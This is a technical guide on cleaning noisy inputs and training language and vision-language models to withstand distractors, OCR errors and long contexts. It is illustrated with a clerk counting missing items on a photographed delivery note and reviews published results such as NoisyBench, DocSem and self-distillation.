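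Long documents should go through the procedure in batches. A model that makes an error on one line in a thousand gets every line of a 2,000-line note right only 14% of the time. With batches of 50 lines, about 95% are right on the first attempt. If the model skips or repeats a line, the numbering shows which batch contains the error, and the software can rerun only that batch.

Code removes errors in counting and adding, but not errors in the labels the model supplies. If the model misreads a tick, the program will compute an exact total from the wrong lines. A clerk with time for only one manual check should therefore compare the labels with the photograph rather than repeat the addition.

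## How to clean inputs and train models to withstand noise

A remedy helps only if it addresses the fault that causes the loss. A sharper photograph, for example, does not help a model that takes its answer from last month's email. The comparisons in the earlier sections show which fault is responsible. When there are several, repairs should follow the input's path from the paper document to the model's reply, because no later step can restore what an earlier one destroyed, such as a digit the camera blurred. The table lists the remedies in that order.

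| Fault | Remedy | What the remedy can destroy | How the damage shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blur, shadow, glare | Retake the photograph | Nothing, if the clerk keeps the first one | – |
| Tilt, page curl | Flatten the image | Marks near the edge of the page | The flattened page has fewer lines or ticks |
| Characters too small for the model | Crop, or photograph at higher resolution | Column headings, delivery number, printed total | Values without a column name, a sum with nothing to compare it to |
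| Good transcripts, worse answers from the image | Transcribe in a separate query | Strikethrough, colour, a tick's place on its line | Two ticks on one line, or a tick on none |
| Lost table structure | Write each row with its column names | Cells that span several rows | Empty or repeated fields |
| Wrong digits | Check totals, use a second reader | Correct values that a model "corrects" | The new value contradicts the photograph |
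| Misleading text | Filter passages | Evidence and later corrections | The answer changes when the removed text returns |
| Evidence spread through a long text | Extract the evidence first | Lines that the model overlooks | Gaps in the line numbers |
| Background too long to keep whole | Summarise it | Exact amounts, dates, exceptions | Numbers in the summary that the source lacks |
| Weaker reasoning in a long context | Send the subtask to a fresh context | Instructions from elsewhere in the conversation | Labels with the wrong meaning |

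### From the photograph to a legible page

If the clerk's photograph is tilted, slightly blurred and in shadow at the bottom, retaking it from directly above in better light fixes all three faults within seconds. If the paper is no longer available, flattening the image is the next best step, though it does not correct blur or uneven light.

Cropping helps when the system would otherwise shrink the page. The A4 scan of 1075 × 1520 pixels described earlier is too large for older Claude models, which allow 1,568 visual tokens. If the table fills half the page's height, the cropped image is 1075 × 760 pixels and needs 39 × 28 = 1,092 tokens, so it keeps its full resolution. The clerk should keep the column headings and the printed total in the cropped image, because later checks depend on them.

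A photograph with more pixels can capture more detail, but enlarging an existing one only spreads the same detail over more pixels. Higher resolution does not always improve results, either. In rendering tests by Sun and colleagues, a compact image in 10-point type gave better results than higher-resolution versions of the same text.

Repairing only the pages that look bad can leave most of the damage in place. *When Harness Beats Scale, and When Reading Beats Both* (Bondarenko and Nikitin, 2026) describes an entry to DocSem, a competition in which a system must calculate a number from a PDF and name the block of text that supports it. The final test used coarse scans with a diagonal watermark. On some pages, the entry's vision-language model transcribed the watermark repeatedly until it ran out of tokens. Bondarenko and Nikitin re-read 38 visibly damaged pages with a larger model, but this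 changed only nine of 1,730 answers, several of them from a number to zero, and did not improve the final score.

### A transcript that keeps its rows together

Transcribing images in a separate step suits models that read text well but answer poorly from images. It should not be the default, because it makes some other models less accurate. It can also preserve the words but lose some of the structure. Du and colleagues had models translate page images either directly or after transcribing them. When Qwen2.5-VL-3B transcribed first, its English-to-Chinese translations scored slightly higher on BLEU, a 100-point measure of word overlap with a reference translation (19.4, up from 18.2), but their similarity in structure fell from 59.0 to 49.6. Gemini 2.5 Pro's Chinese-to-English translations improved on both measures. Both models now have successors.

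One way to protect a table is to repeat the column names in every row, as Bondarenko and Nikitin's system does. A line of the delivery note then reads "Line: 13. Item: door hinges. Amount: 2385. Tick: none." If software later cuts the transcript in two, every line still has its headings. The word "none" matters because an empty field could mean that the item has no tick or that the model failed to transcribe one.

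The next step is to check critical values. Suppose the printed total is 41,310 euros but the transcribed amounts add up to 46,310. Misreading a 3 as an 8 at the start of a four-digit amount would produce this difference of exactly 5,000. The clerk can start with the four-digit amounts that begin with 8 and find that 8160 should be 3160.

Asking the model to verify its own work is a weaker check. When Bondarenko and Nikitin had a model derive its numbers again from the cited text, the share of fully correct results fell by 1.3 points because the check rejected correct fractions. That drop is only two or three of 181 questions and could be due to chance, but the check showed no sign of a benefit.

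Having the model write a program removes arithmetic errors but can make it cite the evidence less accurately. With programs, Qwen2.5-7B gave the right number slightly more often (75.7% instead of 73.5%) but cited exactly the right text much less often (64.6% instead of 95.6%). Programs raised the share of answers that got both right by 28 points for Meno-Lite-0.1, a version of the same model trained further on structured output and other tasks. They made almost no difference for the much larger Qwen2.5-72B. A program for the delivery note should therefore return the line numbers it used as well as the total, so that software can check them against the labelled list.

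### Separating the note from the thread

The transcript is now correct, but it still comes after 8,000 tokens of email. The safest way to remove the email is for the clerk to paste only the delivery note. If software has to select the passages, whether it finds the evidence depends on its search method. The DocSem questions are written to avoid the wording of the passages they ask about. A search that relied mostly on matching words placed the right block among its first three results for 6.6% of questions. Two systems that compare meaning did so for 64.6% and 99.5%.

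Filtering also helps little when the document is short and the model is strong. Qwen2.5-72B answered 88.4% of the DocSem questions correctly when given the whole document, which had 23 to 42 blocks, and 87.3% when given three selected blocks, a difference of two questions.

Even a search by meaning could fail on the clerk's question. "Last month's delivery was six items short" resembles "How many items are missing?" more closely than a line about door hinges, so a filter that ranks passages by similarity could keep the misleading email and discard half the table. Selecting by delivery number or date is safer, though it would remove an email that says "Two of the missing items turned up this morning" without repeating the number. Running a sample of questions with and without the removed text would reveal such cases, because the answers would differ.

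A model can also filter its input by copying out the relevant evidence before it answers. It should quote the lines word for word so that software can check that each quotation appears in the source. The model then answers from a new query that contains only the quotations and the question. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, this method nearly restored Mistral-7B's accuracy on long inputs. It depends on the model finding all the relevant evidence, so for a counting question the model should copy all 20 lines, including those with a tick.

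If the thread has to stay in the context, the question should come last. Lee and colleagues varied the position of distractors and found that performance dropped most when an unrelated chat came after the question, because models tend to answer the last message.

### Summaries and fresh contexts

A summary is shorter than a set of quotations but harder for software to check. A model might shorten the delivery note to "most items arrived, about 8,000 euros outstanding", which is accurate but lacks the detail needed for a claim against the supplier. Summaries suit the thread better than the note.

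Lee and colleagues tested three methods that let a model rework the context, using Gemini 3 to do the rewriting. GEPA repeatedly revises the prompt, Dynamic Cheatsheet keeps a growing sheet of notes, and Agentic Context Engineering maintains a structured playbook. None noticeably improved results on NoisyBench. According to Lee and colleagues, the methods removed only some of the noise, sometimes discarded necessary information and were vulnerable to distractors. But all three build up instructions or notes over many tasks, so rewriting a single message before answering it might still help.

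In the second experiment, Bondarenko and Nikitin kept the source and added a short list of the entities most relevant to the question, such as names and quantities. Qwen3.8-27B improved from 88.4% to 90.1%, which is within the margin of error, but Meno-Lite-0.1 fell from 64.1% to 1.1%. Operators therefore have to test a summary format on the model that will receive it.

Sending the subtask to a fresh context removes the misleading text and shortens the input. Recursive calls extend this idea by having the model divide a task into parts and start a new query for each, with its own short context. Each query returns only its result, which keeps the intermediate work out of the main context. For the delivery note, the main query could find the delivery number in the thread and send lines 1 to 10 and lines 11 to 20 to separate queries. Each would return ten labelled lines, and a program would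 combine them.

Rodionov and colleagues mention recursive calls as a way to keep contexts short but did not test them. Their experiment with repeated checks indirectly supports the idea, because Gemma 4 31B corrected more of its olympiad solutions when the context no longer contained Shakespeare's plays.

Starting a fresh context can remove needed instructions along with the noise. If the clerk explained in an earlier message that a tick means "arrived", the new query has to repeat this. Otherwise a model may take the ticks to mark missing items and report 16 instead of 4. Dividing the table can also drop or duplicate a line at the boundary, which the line numbers will show.

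### Prompts and fine-tuning that changed little

Telling a model to try harder is the simplest remedy for weakened reasoning. Rodionov and colleagues took a prompt from DeepSeek V4 that demands maximum effort and tested it on the olympiad problems placed after Shakespeare's plays. Accuracy rose from 67.8% to 70.5% for Qwen3.5-27B and from 67.0% to 70.9% for Gemma 4 31B, but fell from 64.0% to 61.8% for gpt-oss-120b. Chance could account for each change. The plays also shortened reasoning about as much as they had without the prompt. With the prompt, gpt-oss-120b wrote an average of 27,525 reasoning tokens for a problem alone and about half as many, 13,494, after the plays.

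NoisyBench tested prompting with Corpus-in-Context, a format meant to help a model find and use information in a large collection of documents. The format lowered Qwen3-4B's average score by 2.7% with random documents and 6.2% with random chat, but raised it by 2.0% with hard negatives. These results do not show what effect a plain instruction to ignore irrelevant text would have.

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce example answers. Lee and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B this way on noisy inputs, using target outputs that contained both the useful evidence and the answer. The model's average score fell by 32 to 41%, depending on the type of distractor. They attribute this to catastrophic forgetting, in which training on new examples erases abilities the model already had.

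Rodionov and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo-3-7B without causing such harm, but the fine-tuning restored the length of the model's reasoning more than its accuracy. They took a tenth of the examples from an earlier stage of its training, left some unchanged, and put up to 16,000 tokens of Shakespeare or earlier chat before the others.

| Added text | Points lost before fine-tuning | Points lost after fine-tuning |
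|---|---|---|
| 16,000 tokens of chat | 2.3 | 1.6 |
| 32,000 tokens of chat | 5.4 | 6.3 |
| 32,000 tokens of Shakespeare | 3.1 | 2.3 |

Each value is the drop from the same model's accuracy on MATH-500 problems alone. That accuracy rose from 94.5% to 96.1%, so most of the improvement on noisy inputs is part of a general improvement.

### Rewarding a model for finding the evidence

In reinforcement learning, the model makes several attempts at an answer, and training makes the better ones more likely without prescribing the exact text. Lee and colleagues added a reward for identifying useful evidence, the Rationale-Aware Reward (RARE). The training has four steps.

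1. **Prepare the examples.** Every example has a question and an answer. Some also contain a distractor, a hint or both. The hints are background texts in the style of an encyclopedia, which a language model wrote to help with the question without giving the answer.
2. **Collect attempts.** The model tries each question three times. It copies or paraphrases the useful information into a marked section of its reasoning.
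3. **Judge them.** A second language model gives one reward for a correct final answer and another if the marked section matches the correct reference information.
4. **Adjust the model.** An algorithm named Group Relative Policy Optimization compares each attempt with the others on the same question and shifts the model towards those with above-average rewards.

In the standard form of this algorithm, the comparison is

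advantage of attempt *i* = (reward of attempt *i* − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Suppose the model tries the clerk's question three times. The first attempt copies the four lines without a tick and answers "four". The second also answers "four", but takes the number from an email about another delivery. The third answers "six". If only a correct answer earns a point, the rewards are 1, 1 and 0 and the advantages are 0.71, 0.71 and −1.41, so training reinforces the lucky guess as much as the sound answer. If copying the right lines earns another point, the rewards are 2, 1 and 0 and the advantages are 1.22, 0 and −1.22, so training no longer reinforces the lucky guess. The extra point also helps when all three answers are wrong, because the model can still learn from the attempt that found the right lines.

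The table shows the change in each model's average over the 11 NoisyBench datasets, relative to the same model without training.

| Model and distractor | Fine-tuning | Reward for answers | Reward for answers and evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, random documents | −40.6% | +6.8% | +55.4% |
| Qwen3-4B, random chat | −37.5% | +12.9% | +17.4% |
| Qwen3-4B, hard negatives | −32.2% | +28.2% | +36.1% |
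| Qwen3-30B-A3B, random documents | −29.4% | +1.6% | +4.7% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, random chat | −30.0% | +1.8% | +2.1% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, hard negatives | −33.7% | +1.8% | +6.9% |

The most impressive figure, a 55.4% gain, is almost certainly a mistake. It corresponds to an average of 55.5, but the harmonic mean of the 11 published scores is 44.6, and their ordinary mean is 51.0. By our calculation, the correct gain is about 25%. Most of the advantage over rewarding answers alone comes from one dataset of logic puzzles, BBEH-Mini, where the method scored 33.4 and rewarding answers alone scored 15.9. Without that dataset, the two averages would be 46.2 and 44.4.

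The untrained model's baseline is also uncertain. Untrained Qwen3-4B averaged 35.7 with random documents in this comparison but 45.2 in the main NoisyBench results, a difference Lee and colleagues do not explain. On GPQA-Diamond it scored 22.5%, below the 25% expected from guessing, so many of its replies were probably unusable. Training also rewarded a valid format, so part of the gain may come from more usable replies. Compared with the untrained model's scores in the main results, the trained model did no better with random documents, worse with random chat (40.8 against 46.5) and about the same with hard negatives (33.4 against 32.7).

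The paper reports a 306% gain with hard negatives for the third model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. The model's near-zero score on one dataset inflates this percentage, as with the 80% drop discussed earlier. Its ordinary mean rose 58%, from 26.8 to 42.4, compared with 48% for rewarding answers alone.

Rewarding evidence still did better on average than rewarding answers in all nine combinations of model and distractor, and the share of reasoning that followed a distractor fell during training. The idea is therefore promising, but the size of the benefit is unclear. Operators who can choose any model may find it simpler to use a larger one. Untrained Qwen3-30B-A3B had higher averages than the trained 4B model with all three kinds of distractor. Newer models have since replaced all three of the trained models.

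The gains carried over to new text and longer inputs. The test documents and chats came from different collections than the training material, and most test distractors had more than 12,000 tokens, while training prompts had at most 4,096. Accuracy on clean inputs also improved. But the test used the same three types of distractor as the training, so it does not show whether a model trained this way can handle a new type, let alone OCR errors or a blurred photograph.

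### Training on the model's own reasoning from text

The other successful method, which Sun and colleagues call self-distillation, trains a model on its own output. It is meant for models that reason well from text but answer too briefly from images.

1. The model solves the training questions of GSM8K or MMLU as digital text and writes out its reasoning.
2. The researchers keep only the solutions that end with the right answer.
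3. They turn each question into an image and pair it with the reasoning that the model produced from the text.
4. They train the model to produce that reasoning from the image. The vision encoder stays fixed, and a method called LoRA trains a small set of additional weights in the language model.

After training on GSM8K, Qwen3-VL-8B answered 92.7% of the test questions correctly from images, up from 30.7% and close to its 94.1% from text. InternVL3-8B's gap between text and image accuracy on the same benchmark shrank from 35.5 points to 0.2. Both models now have successors.

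The second step made little difference. In a version that also trained the vision encoder, Qwen3-VL-8B reached 92.6% with only correct solutions and 91.3% with all solutions. Training the vision encoder alone gave 85.3%, so better image vectors can also close most of the gap, which agrees with the experiment by Lau and colleagues.

The results on other benchmarks are mixed. InternVL3-8B, trained on GSM8K, improved from 33.9% to 68.0% on images of MMLU questions. Its accuracy on the text versions also rose, from 59.8% to 75.2%, so it apparently learned something useful for both forms, perhaps to write out its steps. Qwen3-VL-8B's gap between text and image accuracy on MMLU shrank from 7.4 to 2.8 points, but its image accuracy rose by only 1.7 points, so its text accuracy must have fallen by at least 2.9 (our calculation). When the researchers trained it on MMLU, the gap shrank to 0.5 points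 while text accuracy fell by at least 6.2. These losses contradict the paper's claim that text performance stayed the same or improved in every case. Anyone who uses the method should compare both accuracies before and after training, because the gap can shrink even when text accuracy falls.

None of these results shows resistance to unseen image noise, because the main training and test images all contained crisp text. Scores stayed largely stable on MMMU-Pro, a benchmark of university-level questions with pictures, but that benchmark does not test bad photographs either. Training on damaged images might help, but it could also teach the model a dangerous habit of writing down values it cannot read. This happens when the target reasoning correctly states a digit that is illegible in the image. The target should instead mark the digit as unclear.

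### What to measure before relying on the system

A good score doesn't justify accepting a system if the test documents differ from those it will process. Bondarenko and Nikitin's system gave both the correct number and the correct evidence for 85.3% of the DocSem validation questions, but for 13.6% of those in the final test. The validation files were clean digital documents, and the team had checked the test files for corruption without looking at the pages. They now recommend checking whether pages are digital or scanned and whether they contain a text layer, as well as their resolution, any watermarks and running headers, and the number of pages and blocks.

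The system did much worse on real scans than on simulated ones. When the team later turned the validation documents into coarse, watermarked scans, the version with a vision-language reader scored 75.6%, compared with 82.5% on the originals. On the real test, only 17.6% of its answers were right. The real scans were dirtier, the documents were longer and their block labels were harder to restore, so comparing the two scores does not isolate the effect of image quality. Even so, the gap shows that a company needs to test the system on real photographs of its own delivery notes, taken by the people who will use it.

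For such a test, the company should record:

- **Complete success.** The share of notes on which the count, the cost and the list of missing lines are all right.
- **Loss through noise.** Retention and instability on paired clean and noisy versions, to show which repair to try next.
- **Undetected errors.** The share of notes with a wrong result that passed every automatic check.
- **Unusable replies.** Refusals, cut-off answers and missing lines, counted separately.

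Undetected errors matter most, because nobody will correct them. A test that finds no errors is convincing only if the sample is large. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no error in *n* independent notes is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. After 50 notes without an error, the true rate could be as high as 5.8%, with 95% confidence. Ruling out a rate above 1% with the same confidence takes 299 such notes. The company should repeat the test when it changes the model, the image settings or the prompt, since each can shift the results.

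### When to send a page to a person

Some warning signs can be detected without knowing the right answers. In DocSem, changing only the page reader changed the answers to 89.6% of the test questions. Such disagreement means that the answers depend more on how the pages are read than on the document itself. Another sign was how much evidence the system cited. Every training question needed only one block, but the system cited three or more on 32.5% of the test questions.

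A third sign is the share of very common words, such as "the" and "of", in the transcript. The median share was 22.4% on validation pages and 9.1% on test pages, because poor OCR breaks up even simple words. This sign works for letters and reports but not for delivery notes, which have few such words.

Correct formatting is weak evidence that an answer is right. In DocSem, the share of answers that cited a non-existent block fell from 3.5% to 1.7% between the second and third attempts, but the score barely changed.

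Whether a warning justifies a manual check depends on the cost of an error. If a person catches every mistake, checking a page is worthwhile when

chance of an undetected error > cost of checking / cost of an error

Suppose it costs 2 euros for a person to check a note and 60 euros if a wrong claim gets through. A check is then worthwhile when the chance of an error is above 1 in 30, or 3.3%. In an invented test of 300 notes, 240 have no warning and 2 of these are wrong (0.8%), while 60 have a warning and 15 of these are wrong (25%). Only the notes with a warning should therefore go to a person. Checking them costs 120 euros and the two remaining errors cost another 120, for a total of 240 euros, compared with 600 for checking every note and 1,020 for checking none.

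The threshold should account for uncertainty. With 2 errors in 240 notes, the true rate could be as high as about 2.6%, still below 3.3%. With 2 errors in 100 notes, it could be over 6%, and the company would need more data before leaving that group unchecked.

A person should review some pages whatever the average error rate, including notes with an illegible amount, a missing line number, or a sum that still differs from the printed total after a new photograph. Sometimes a partial review is enough. Suppose the clerk's amounts match the printed total and two separate listings both contain lines 1 to 20, but only one has a tick on line 7. The system should show the clerk the strip of the photograph with line 7. If the tick is there, the reply can go out with four missing items and 7,960 euros.
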